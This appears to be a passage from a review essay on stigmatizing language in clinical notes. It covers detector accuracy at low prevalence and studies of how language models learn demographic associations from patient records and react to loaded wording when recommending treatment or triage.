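Weiner's team studied patients with substance use disorders, and clinicians have more reason to write a word like "abuse" in these patients' notes than in those of someone with a broken wrist. The type of note also matters. Admission notes and discharge summaries tend to be long and cover the patient's history, so a listed term has more chances to appear in them than in a two-line update.

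Counting patients instead of notes raises the figure further. Suppose each note has a 2.5% chance of containing a listed term and a patient has 30 notes. If the notes were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%. Real notes are not independent, partly because clinicians copy them and partly because most of the language appears in a few patients' records. In the 2025 study by Walker and colleagues, the typical patient had no stigmatizing labels, but one had 90.

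The 64% in Harrigian's labeled data mainly reflects how the researchers built the collection and is not an estimate of prevalence. They found the snippets by searching for keywords, so every snippet contains one. They also took at least 30 snippets for each keyword where they could, so rare words are overrepresented. Chen and colleagues nevertheless compare the 64% with Weiner's 42.8% and attribute the difference to a broader set of terms.

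### What a flag is worth

How far to trust a flag depends on how common the language is, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector has 93% sensitivity and 97% specificity, meaning that it leaves alone 97% of the notes without stigmatizing language. Here is what it would do with 100,000 notes:

| | 2.5% of notes contain the language | 25% of notes contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with the language | 2,500 | 25,000 |
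| Correct flags | 2,325 | 23,250 |
| False flags | 2,925 | 2,250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 91% |

In the first case, the detector seldom makes a mistake on any one note, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless notes are so numerous that 3% of them outnumber all the stigmatizing ones. At this rate, only about 4% of the flags from the best setup in the study by Xavier and colleagues would be right, because its specificity is much lower.

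The fine-tuned model in the addiction study also scored lower when stigmatizing language was rare. Its macro F1 was 0.978 on a Wisconsin sample in which half of the notes contained such language, and 0.759 on the full collection, in which 0.72% did. If its sensitivity stayed about the same, a little over a third of the notes it flagged in the full collection were flagged correctly.

False flags also distort estimates of prevalence. In the 2.5% example, the detector flags 5,250 notes, so a researcher who simply counted flags would report 5.25%, more than double the true rate. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the correction is easy:

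true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0525 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.025, or 2.5%. The sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on notes like the ones in question. At low prevalence, a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the true specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the same flagged share would imply a rate of about 1.4%.

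Searching with a lexicon first reduces false flags, because the classifier then receives only sentences that contain a listed term. In the notes that Walker and colleagues searched, 31% to 44% of those matches were stigmatizing, a far higher rate than among sentences in general. But the search misses insults that are too new or unusual to be listed. Models that read whole notes can find some of these. When an addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned model in the addiction study had apparently flagged by mistake, 10 contained stigmatizing language that the original labels had missed.

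### Neutral sentences that are false

A detector that judges only wording cannot find a false statement in neutral language, such as "walks independently" in the record of a woman who uses a wheelchair. The same words would be true of another patient, and the detector has to treat both records the same way. More labeled examples or a stronger model would not help, because the sentence doesn't contain the fact that separates the two cases.

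A different program could compare notes and point out that another entry mentions a wheelchair. This warning would be useful, but it would not show which entry is wrong, or whether she started using the wheelchair between the two. If every note repeats the phrase, there may be no contradiction to find, and someone would have to ask her.

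## Associations a model learns in training

A model trained on notes that contain many demeaning descriptions of one group may still describe all groups alike. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether models learn to repeat such descriptions from their training data. Most studies examine a finished model, so they can show that the model treats groups differently but usually not why.

### What counts as inheritance

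Strictly speaking, a model inherits an association if it describes a group differently because of the records it was trained on. Suppose a model writes "claims" more often about women's pain than about men's. It may have learned this from hospital notes, but also from novels, web forums or the human ratings used to improve a chatbot's answers. The ideal test is to give the same questions to two copies of the model, one trained with the records and one without. If only the first copy writes "claims" more often about women, the records are the cause.

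Two other effects are easy to confuse with inheritance. A model can react to loaded wording in a note. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the wording while keeping the patient the same. A model can also put stigmatizing wording into a draft, perhaps because of its training or perhaps because the clinician used those words in the conversation.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
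|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparison | Whether the model trained on the records | The starting model and the questions | The records caused the association |
| Identity swap | The stated group, such as sex | The model and the rest of the text | The model treats the groups differently, for whatever reason |
| Wording swap | The wording of a record | The model, the facts and the person | The model reacts to wording |
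| Check of drafts | The text, from source to draft | The conversation or record behind it | The model adds or drops judgments |

Identity swaps are by far the most common test, because anyone who can send questions to a model can run one. A training comparison requires access to records, the computing power to train on them, and a copy of the model from before that training.

### How a model copies and exaggerates a difference

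Training moves a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that at some point in a note, clinicians always write either "claims" or "reports", and choose "claims" in a share q of cases. If the model gives "claims" a probability of p, its average penalty is:

average penalty = −q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. So the model does best by matching the clinicians' frequency exactly. If clinicians write "claims" in 55% of notes about one group and 45% of notes about another, a well-trained model that can tell the groups apart will give the word probabilities close to 0.55 and 0.45, a difference about as large as the one in the notes.

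The difference can grow when the model generates text. If the software always picks the most likely word, it writes "claims" every time for the first group and never for the second, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes 100. Many systems instead adjust the probabilities with a temperature setting, then pick words at random according to the adjusted probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the gap unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles it, turning 55% into about 60% and 45% into about 40%.

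Models exaggerate in practice, and temperature is only part of the reason. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had an open model called OLMo invent patients with particular illnesses. Women made up 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64% in American studies. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and 76%. The team used a temperature of 0.7 for such descriptions, which by itself would raise 64% to only 69%, and 76% to 84%, so the model's probabilities must already have favored women more than the American figures do. This could happen without any hospital records in the training data, perhaps because written accounts of these illnesses feature women more often than clinics see them, or because the later training that turns a model into a chatbot narrowed its range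 of answers.

### Race without the word for it

A model can copy a difference between groups only if the text contains something that distinguishes them. Clinical notes seldom state a patient's race. Only 4.3% of the Boston discharge summaries used in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) mentioned it. But a model can infer unstated information such as race from other details, called proxies.

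Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how well programs could infer patients' self-reported race from nurses' notes. They took notes on 28,032 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III (Boston) and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center (New York), and deleted words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" before training several programs on them. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. The best program scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

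"Sickle cell disease" and "asthma" pointed to Black race because both conditions are more common among Black patients. Other clues probably reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White race, although there is no medical reason for Black patients to bruise less, and staff may be worse at spotting damage on darker skin. The notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. In one case, adding that a patient's family was "loving and caring" changed a program's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

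When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.73, still well above chance. Deleting a list of revealing words would therefore not prevent a model from predicting race from the notes.

The study is also known for finding that people can't identify a patient's race from the redacted notes. Physicians did find this difficult, but the test doesn't show that they are worse at it than software. The researchers showed ten of the notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, and the physicians did about as well as the model on those ten.

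Adam and colleagues then tested whether a program could pass on a racial bias using only such clues. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They made up treatment decisions in which eligible Black patients got the treatment less often, then trained a simple statistical model on those decisions, with only the redacted notes and the condition as inputs. When the gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. When the gap was 30 points, it recommended treatment nearly 10 points less often for them.

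In this experiment, the researchers created the bias and assigned the condition at random, so the program could only have inherited the bias from its training data. However, it inherited a biased decision rather than a way of describing people. The program also wasn't a language model, and a more capable model might infer race more accurately and reproduce more of the gap.

Sex is probably easier to infer than race. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work that found sex easy to predict from MIMIC notes. Many disabilities must be easier still, since a note is of little use unless it records the patient's diagnosis, wheelchair use and care needs. These proxies also complicate identity swaps. If a tester changes "woman" to "man" but leaves other clues in place, the model gets mixed information, and the test may understate how differently the model treats women and men.

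### One model before and after training on notes

The study closest to the ideal test dates from 2020. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, began with SciBERT, a version of BERT that had trained on scientific text. They trained it further on about two million MIMIC-III notes. Both versions then filled in blanks in sentences written in the style of a note, such as "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history. The researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words using a log-probability bias score:

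score = log(probability of the word with the condition stated / baseline probability of the word)

The baseline adjusts for how readily the model would use that word anyway. A score of zero means that the condition makes no difference, and a negative score means that it makes the word less likely. These are the scores for four of the eight topics the team tested, with the share of men among the patients whose discharge notes mention each one:

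| Topic | SciBERT: male, female words | After training on notes: male, female words | Men among these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.100, 0.251 | 0.205, −0.865 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | 0.413, 0.437 | 0.440, −0.402 | 55.8% |
| HIV | 0.129, 0.317 | 0.616, −1.247 | 64.6% |
| Mental illness | −0.414, −0.164 | 0.084, −0.263 | 48.4% |

After training on notes, mentioning diabetes multiplied the probability of male words by e^0.205, or about 1.23, and that of female words by e^−0.865, or about 0.42, assuming natural logarithms. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.9, the factor by which the odds shifted toward male words. The same calculation for SciBERT gives 0.86, a slight shift toward female words that could be chance. Male and female scores differed significantly for two of the eight topics before the training on notes and for seven afterward.

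The starting model and the test sentences were the same, so the further training caused the change. This is good evidence that training on records can alter how a model links sex and illness. Zhang and colleagues interpret the change as a shift toward whichever sex has more patients with the condition in the notes, and they consider some of this shift unwanted. Hypertension, for example, is about equally common in women and men, but the notes mention it more often for men.

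Their figures only partly fit this explanation. Men made up about 56% of the records in their datasets for other tests and the same share of the patients with diabetes. A mention of diabetes is therefore almost no help in predicting a patient's sex, and a model that copied the frequencies exactly should have scored near zero for both. Most patients with mental illness were women, yet the model moved toward male words. Training may have exaggerated small differences, or the score may reflect something else. The researchers suggest that the model became more confident partly because the test sentences use vocabulary common in notes.

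The comparison also lacked a third model trained on a similar amount of other text. A stricter experiment would train one copy of the model on the real notes and another on the same notes with the patients' sexes randomly reassigned. Both copies would learn the shorthand, but only the first could learn which conditions the notes connect with women or men.

The test's main limitation for studying stigmatizing language is that it measured words for men and women. A model that predicts a patient with diabetes is a man doesn't demean anyone, although it could make a mistake about a woman. The paper does include a much uglier example. Given a sentence about a patient who became belligerent and violent and was then "sent to" somewhere, the model filled in "hospital" if the patient was White and "prison" if the patient was Black. But that result came from SciBERT before it was trained on the Boston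 notes, so those notes can't have been the cause.

Zhang and colleagues also used the model trained on notes for 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying patients with heart failure. In 13 tasks, the share of true cases it found differed significantly between women and men, and in eight of those the share was higher for men. They didn't run SciBERT on the same tasks, so these gaps show bias but not where it came from.

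BERT models fill in blanks rather than write notes. None of the studies here repeats the comparison with a model that writes text, such as NYU Langone's Lang1. NYU Langone would be well placed to do so, since its researchers built Lang1 and have the notes.

### Other evidence about the cause

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, a French study by Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), includes a weaker version of the before-and-after comparison. The researchers took facts such as occupation, marital status and smoking from 958 hospital notes and removed gendered word forms. Nine models then guessed each patient's sex on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. Most associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women. Many of the nine human volunteers who tried the same task did too, although some volunteers mostly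 chose the middle of the scale.

Three of the nine models had extra training on medical data, and they leaned slightly further in the same directions as their general counterparts. This is consistent with models inheriting associations from their training data, but two of the three were built on Llama 3 and compared with the later Llama 3.3. "Medical data" can also mean textbooks and exam questions, so the result is little evidence about the effect of training on records.

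In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested whether ClinicalBERT's associations matched word counts in the MIMIC-III notes it had trained on. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes and measured how the probabilities of certain words changed. Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

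The evidence in Soetan's study is too weak to support its conclusions that the model generates most of the bias itself and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough. ClinicalBERT had learned from other text before it was trained on the notes, and the study doesn't test that earlier version. The word counts also seem to come from a very small sample. Every rate given for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 words, which is what a sample of about 2,400 words would produce. In a sample that small, "refused" would have occurred only three times.

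A model could learn an association from institutional records that looks nothing like their word counts, because it learns from whole sentences. It could also match the counts by coincidence, having learned the association from other data. Only comparing models trained with and without the records can show whether the association came from them.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers deliberately trained three such associations into Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training taught the model only which answer to select, without any reasoning. So a model can learn to link a group to a medical decision from answers alone, such as the outcomes a hospital uses for fine-tuning. But these researchers chose the biases in advance, and real records contain weaker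 and messier patterns.

### Care records with the sex changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, ran the most detailed identity swap on social care records. The texts were social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in a London borough, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each text with the person's sex changed, then checked that the two versions matched sentence by sentence apart from gendered words. He left out texts about domestic violence and texts that wouldn't make sense with the sex changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

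Four models summarized both versions at six different lengths. Two were recent at the time, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were from 2019, BART and T5. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between women and men in tone, topics or individual words. Gemma's differed in many ways. The table shows how often certain terms appeared in its summaries:

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
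|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with a remark about the document. In one pair, the man's summary described a 78-year-old "with a complex medical history", while the woman's began by saying that the text described a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house. In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's had "health complications" instead.

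Very little of this is stigmatizing language. One summary called a man "a disabled individual", while the matching one called the woman "a wheelchair user", a term many people would prefer. Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone, so men would seem to be treated worse if tone were the only measure. But councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads that a woman copes well "despite" her impairments may give her less care. Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found that models had added a term missing from the original only 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities. The differences between Gemma's summaries of men and women therefore arose mainly because it left out women's problems, rather than because it invented problems for men.

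The older models sometimes added a judgment for one sex but not the other. One pair of BART's summaries was the same except that the woman's ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could easily be chance. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still influence a social worker.

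Gemma's different treatment of women and men is unlikely to be due to chance, since a second test on around 400 artificial case notes produced similar results. But the finding applies to one version of Gemma from 2024, so a council would have to test the model it uses now. The study doesn't show that training on records caused the difference. It used care records as input, and nothing indicates that Gemma had trained on any. Google and Meta used different training text and methods, and any of these differences could explain why Meta's model treated women and men alike and Gemma didn't.

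### Identity swaps with little or no effect

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found no reliable difference between patients by race or sex. Each model read short cases about people in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The cases were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which the researchers either stated or suggested through a name.

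The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man. At the usual threshold, about 70 of these would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no differences remained significant. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. When the researchers applied the correction within each model separately, the few significant differences favored Black patients.

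The choice of model mattered far more. The White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

The paper is valuable partly because it considers the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same. If repeating a question changes 9% of a model's decisions, a 9% change after an identity swap is not evidence of bias. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models in which this floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In their earlier work on emergency triage, changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The 9.9% could be mostly noise, but the 43.8% probably isn't.

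The null result on pain is convincing for the ratings but weaker for opioid decisions, where the first of the paper's two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Many of the models were small, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were much less capable than the best available in late 2026. More importantly for the question of language, the researchers saved but did not analyze the one-sentence reason each model had to give for its pain assessment, which is where a phrase like "claims severe pain" would appear.

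In other audits, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated some groups differently on the same collection of 50 cases, and in a study of six models, adding demographic details changed about 20% of answers to medical exam questions. Another audit that Young and Matthews review compared triage decisions with what later happened to the patients. Models gave harmful priorities to people with a psychiatric history, homeless people and people who used drugs, but race, language and insurance had no such effect. This resembles the pattern in New York's public hospitals, where homelessness and substance use were more closely associated with stigmatizing language than race was. The resemblance suggests that models may have learned from stigmatizing records to discount these patients, but they could have learned it from many other kinds of text.

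### Looking inside models

A model might also contain an association that its answers don't reveal. Developers train chatbots to respond carefully to questions that mention race or sex, and this training may change the answers without removing the association. Some researchers therefore look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Ahsan and colleagues found that OLMo represents a patient's sex in a fairly specific place. They recorded the activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", doubled them, and inserted them into one middle layer while the model wrote descriptions of fictional patients with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis. All the patients were then described as men, and little else about the descriptions changed. The model's representation of race was more spread out and harder to alter.

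The team then used this technique on 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by patients with anxiety. OLMo classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female setting than with the male one, and about 8 points more often with the Black setting than with the White one. The second difference varied considerably with how the question was phrased. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the first difference may reflect a real pattern, but that pattern isn't evidence about a particular patient.

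Ahsan and Wallace looked more directly for demeaning associations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a recognizable topic. They searched two Gemma 2 models for the feature that best predicted whether a Boston discharge summary was about a Black or a White patient. That feature responded to "Black" and "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

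The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' written explanations never gave race as a reason, so a clinician who read them would not have known that it affected the answers.

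These numbers overstate what happens in ordinary use. The feature responds to violence and prison as well as race, so strengthening it may suggest violence to the model directly, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of race. When the researchers switched off the race features in more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of cocaine abuse in a patient's history, the models' preference for "yes" or "no" changed by less than 3%.

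Neither study traces an association to its source. Ahsan and Wallace used hospital notes to find the feature, but it already existed in Gemma 2, which could have learned to connect Black people with prison from news reports, crime fiction or research papers. To find out what records contribute, researchers could train a small open model further on hospital notes and check whether the feature responds more strongly to words like "belligerent" and "noncompliant" than before.

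## How models react to stigmatizing wording in a record

Testers swap the wording of a note to find out whether a model reacts to loaded phrases. In 2026, Huang and colleagues gave nine models stigmatizing and neutral notes about the same patients. All nine recommended less treatment when given the stigmatizing notes.

### Four patients and 21 loaded phrases

Clinical experts on the team wrote neutral notes about four fictional patients: a wheelchair user with a sickle cell pain crisis, a person with obesity and knee pain, a person with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), and a person with widespread pain who suspects fibromyalgia, a condition that no scan or blood test can confirm. They prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements for each note, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. The researchers then put 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 of these into the note at random, or 1, 4 or 7 of a single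 type. Including the neutral original, each note had 15 versions.

They produced 128 copies of every version by varying the patient's name, age, sex and race. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so for them they varied sexual orientation instead of race. Each model received 1,920 notes per condition, and the nine models together received about 69,000. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several open Chinese models.

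After each note, the model chose one of four treatments, which the researchers scored by how much care they involved:

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a painkiller that is not an opioid | Morphine 4 mg, or 1 mg of hydromorphone, a stronger opioid | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity and knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
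| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove excess fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
| Possible fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer pregabalin, a pain drug, or complete forms for adjustments at work | Both |

A higher score means more care, or care closer to what the patient asked for, but not necessarily better care. Some doctors would reasonably decline to order both an MRI and a surgical consultation for a knee with no significant swelling.

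The models also filled in a ten-question survey designed for clinicians. The questions cover how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice or abuse drugs. A model's answers don't show that it likes or dislikes anyone. Some questions also nearly repeat the notes, so a model that has just read "noncompliant" has good reason to answer that the patient may ignore medical advice.

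### What one phrase did, and what more did

A single stigmatizing phrase lowered both treatment and attitude scores by a statistically significant amount, and additional phrases lowered them further. Some models' treatment choices hardly changed for some conditions, but attitude scores fell for every model and condition.

This steady decline makes it unlikely that the result is a fluke. But the 128 copies of each note differ only in personal details, so the study in effect contains only four patients. The finding about a single phrase is therefore convincing for these notes but less certain for others.

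Doubt lowered treatment scores the most, and blame had the largest effect on attitude scores. The effect of doubt makes some sense, because whether to believe a patient's pain score directly affects which painkiller to give. Treatment scores fell furthest for the patient with possible fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that, with no test to confirm the illness, a model has little to rely on except the clinician's account. This drop may be the study's most important result for disabled people, because one of the choices was whether to complete the forms the patient needed for adjustments at work.

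The models ranked differently on the two scales. Qwen and DeepSeek had the largest drops in treatment scores, and GLM had the smallest. Gemini had the largest drop in attitude scores, and Claude had the smallest. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with a sympathetic tone makes stable treatment decisions.

Huang and colleagues also compared the effect of wording with that of the patient's name, age, sex, race and sexual orientation. They measured association using Cramér's V for treatment choices and eta squared for attitudes, both of which run from 0 to 1. Wording had a far larger effect on both treatment choices and attitudes. They conclude that wording is replacing demographics as the main route for bias in medical AI.

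Four notes are too few to support that broad a conclusion. Loaded phrases appeared throughout many of the notes, while a demographic change altered only a few words. Other cases can produce large differences between groups. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same neurological symptoms for young women and men. The model recommended the emergency room for 6.7% of the women and 96.7% of the men.

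### Replacements that also change the facts

Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, and they attribute every difference in the answers to wording. But some of their replacements also change what the note asserts. Here are four, slightly shortened:

| Patient | Neutral | Stigmatizing | What changes besides tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | Has remained abstinent from alcohol for 18 months | Claims to have remained abstinent for 18 months | Abstinence is no longer an established fact |
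| Sickle cell disease | Had difficulty getting to a recent appointment | No-showed for his last appointment | The obstacle disappears |
| Possible fibromyalgia | Hopes that medication will enable him to exercise | Refuses to exercise unless he gets medication | A hope becomes a condition |
| Obesity and knee pain | Apparent pain when bearing weight | Dramatic wincing when bearing weight | Nothing |

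Recent drinking can affect whether a patient is eligible for a transplant, so a careful doctor might also respond differently to the two cirrhosis notes. "Dramatic wincing" adds only a suggestion that the patient is exaggerating. The experiment shows that models react to stigmatizing notes, but not how much of the reaction is due to wording alone.

The 2018 experiment on human readers had the same weakness. The sickle cell note reuses much of that experiment's text, including the friends outside McDonald's and the girlfriend's shoes on the bed. That text was already public, so it may have been in some models' training data. This could have affected their answers, perhaps by making the case easier to recognise as a test of bias.

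The team has published its notes, code and raw outputs, so other researchers could test each replacement separately. If "dramatic wincing" and similar phrases lowered treatment scores on their own, that would be much stronger evidence of a wording effect.

Huang and colleagues also write that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. Their experiment had no human readers, so it can't show that models react more strongly than clinicians do.

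### Longer reasoning and rewriting the note

In the main experiment, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. They then tested two remedies on the model that had reacted most strongly for each medical condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

Letting the model reason for longer before choosing a treatment was the more successful remedy. Loaded phrases still lowered the treatment scores, but by less. The benefit shrank as the number of phrases grew, and it nearly vanished for Gemini on the cirrhosis note.

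The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language, then choose a treatment based on the rewrite. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than longer reasoning, and neither remedy improved attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues interpret the weak result for rewriting as a sign that models have trouble identifying language that affects them. But the result may be partly due to missing facts that the rewriter can't restore. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient had trouble getting to his appointment because he has to wheel himself three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note includes the journey but doesn't connect it to the missed appointment. A model told to add nothing can change "no-showed" to "missed", but it can't supply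 the reason. Even a perfect rewrite would therefore differ from the neutral note, so the test may understate how well models can remove loaded wording.

Better instructions might also help. Naming the suspect keyword helped when Landi's team tested models as detectors, so a program could mark possible phrases before the model rewrites them. Huang's team used the same model for both steps because it considered a separate filter impractical. A filter may be impractical for an emergency decision but less so for a summary prepared overnight.

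Telling a model to ignore style seems to achieve little, at least with small models. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, gave three Qwen2.5 models 300 medical exam questions, each written in three patient voices with the same correct answer. A prompt telling the models to focus on clinical evidence and ignore writing style or background unless clinically relevant did not significantly improve accuracy. With this prompt, the largest model still answered 31.67% of the questions correctly in one voice and incorrectly in another, compared with 32.00% under an ordinary prompt. For the smallest model, the share rose from 36.67% under the ordinary prompt to 43.00%.

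These changes were to how patients speak, not how clinicians describe them, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. Stronger models may follow such an instruction better. Longer reasoning currently has the best evidence among the prompting remedies, but a hospital that uses it should still test whether its model reacts to stigmatizing wording in notes.

### Emergency patients with one added detail

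Huang's patients are fictional, so their outcomes can't be checked. A study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, used real emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that is the source of the MIMIC data. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired patients whose conditions were about equally severe at first, then asked three open models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. With no extra details in the records, the models identified the higher-risk patient well above chance.

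The researchers then added details to the records, such as substance use or frequent emergency visits. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they made 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

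These percentages are the highest across models and hospitals, so the typical effect was smaller. Models also sometimes change their answers when the question stays the same, so the percentages need to be compared with that baseline rate. The frequent-visitor detail did harm in every model and both sets of records, which is more persuasive evidence.

Stigmatizing phrasing caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral phrasing of what Alexander calls the same idea. But the phrases that UT Southwestern contrasts differ in their facts as well as their wording. One contrast is between "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the past 12 months". The count of visits contains no loaded word, and it omits the chronic conditions that might explain the visits. Another is between "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin,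 last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day may be at risk of an overdose, while someone on stable treatment may not be.

A test of wording alone would compare "frequent flyer, 17 visits in the past 12 months" with the same count without the nickname. For heroin, it could compare "junkie, shot up today" with "injected heroin today". Without such pairs, the range of 1.4 to 7.1 points combines the effects of facts and wording.

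The study still matters because facts associated with stigma can evidently move a patient down the queue. Editing them out of the note would not solve the problem, because the next doctor may need to know about heroin use or a psychiatric emergency. The psychiatric result also concerns many disabled people, though it shows a reaction to their medical history rather than to demeaning language about them.

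Even the comparison with real outcomes is limited, because the researchers added the details and the patient who deteriorated may never have made 17 visits. If real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that gave them lower priority could be right on average, though wrong about this patient. Researchers could test this by checking the model's choices for patients who did visit that often.

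### Proxies in triage

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested a wider range of details on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. The 32 proxies included insurance, missed appointments and arrival by ambulance. For each, Zhang used a favorable and an unfavorable sentence, such as one saying the patient "consistently attends medical appointments" and one saying the patient has "a history of missed appointments". The model was given the sentence with the patient's main complaint and vital signs, taken from 220 visits in a public sample of MIMIC-IV. It then rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale triage nurses use that runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

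For three quarters of the 32 proxies, the favorable and unfavorable sentences led to significantly different ratings. Chance would produce only one or two such differences. However, unfavorable sentences could make the model rate a patient as more urgent, the opposite of the effect of stigmatizing notes in the study by Huang and colleagues. Some of the sentences also contained facts that could matter, such as a recent hospital discharge or fear of a violent partner. These results show that background details affect the model's ratings, but not that the model treats people worse when they are described unfavorably.

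A few proxies moved the rating in the same direction whether the sentence was favorable or unfavorable. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. But the comparison case had no added sentence, so it may be that almost any addition can change a rating. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), irrelevant but plausible additions changed Gemini's diagnosis in 40% of the manipulated scenarios and ChatGPT's in 30%. A third version of each case, with an added sentence about something like the weather, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

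Zhang also found that White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of similar urgency. Since the model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, it could rate White patients as more urgent without using their race. Records can pass on a difference between groups this way even when every sentence in them is neutral and true.

### The argument that models inherit these reactions

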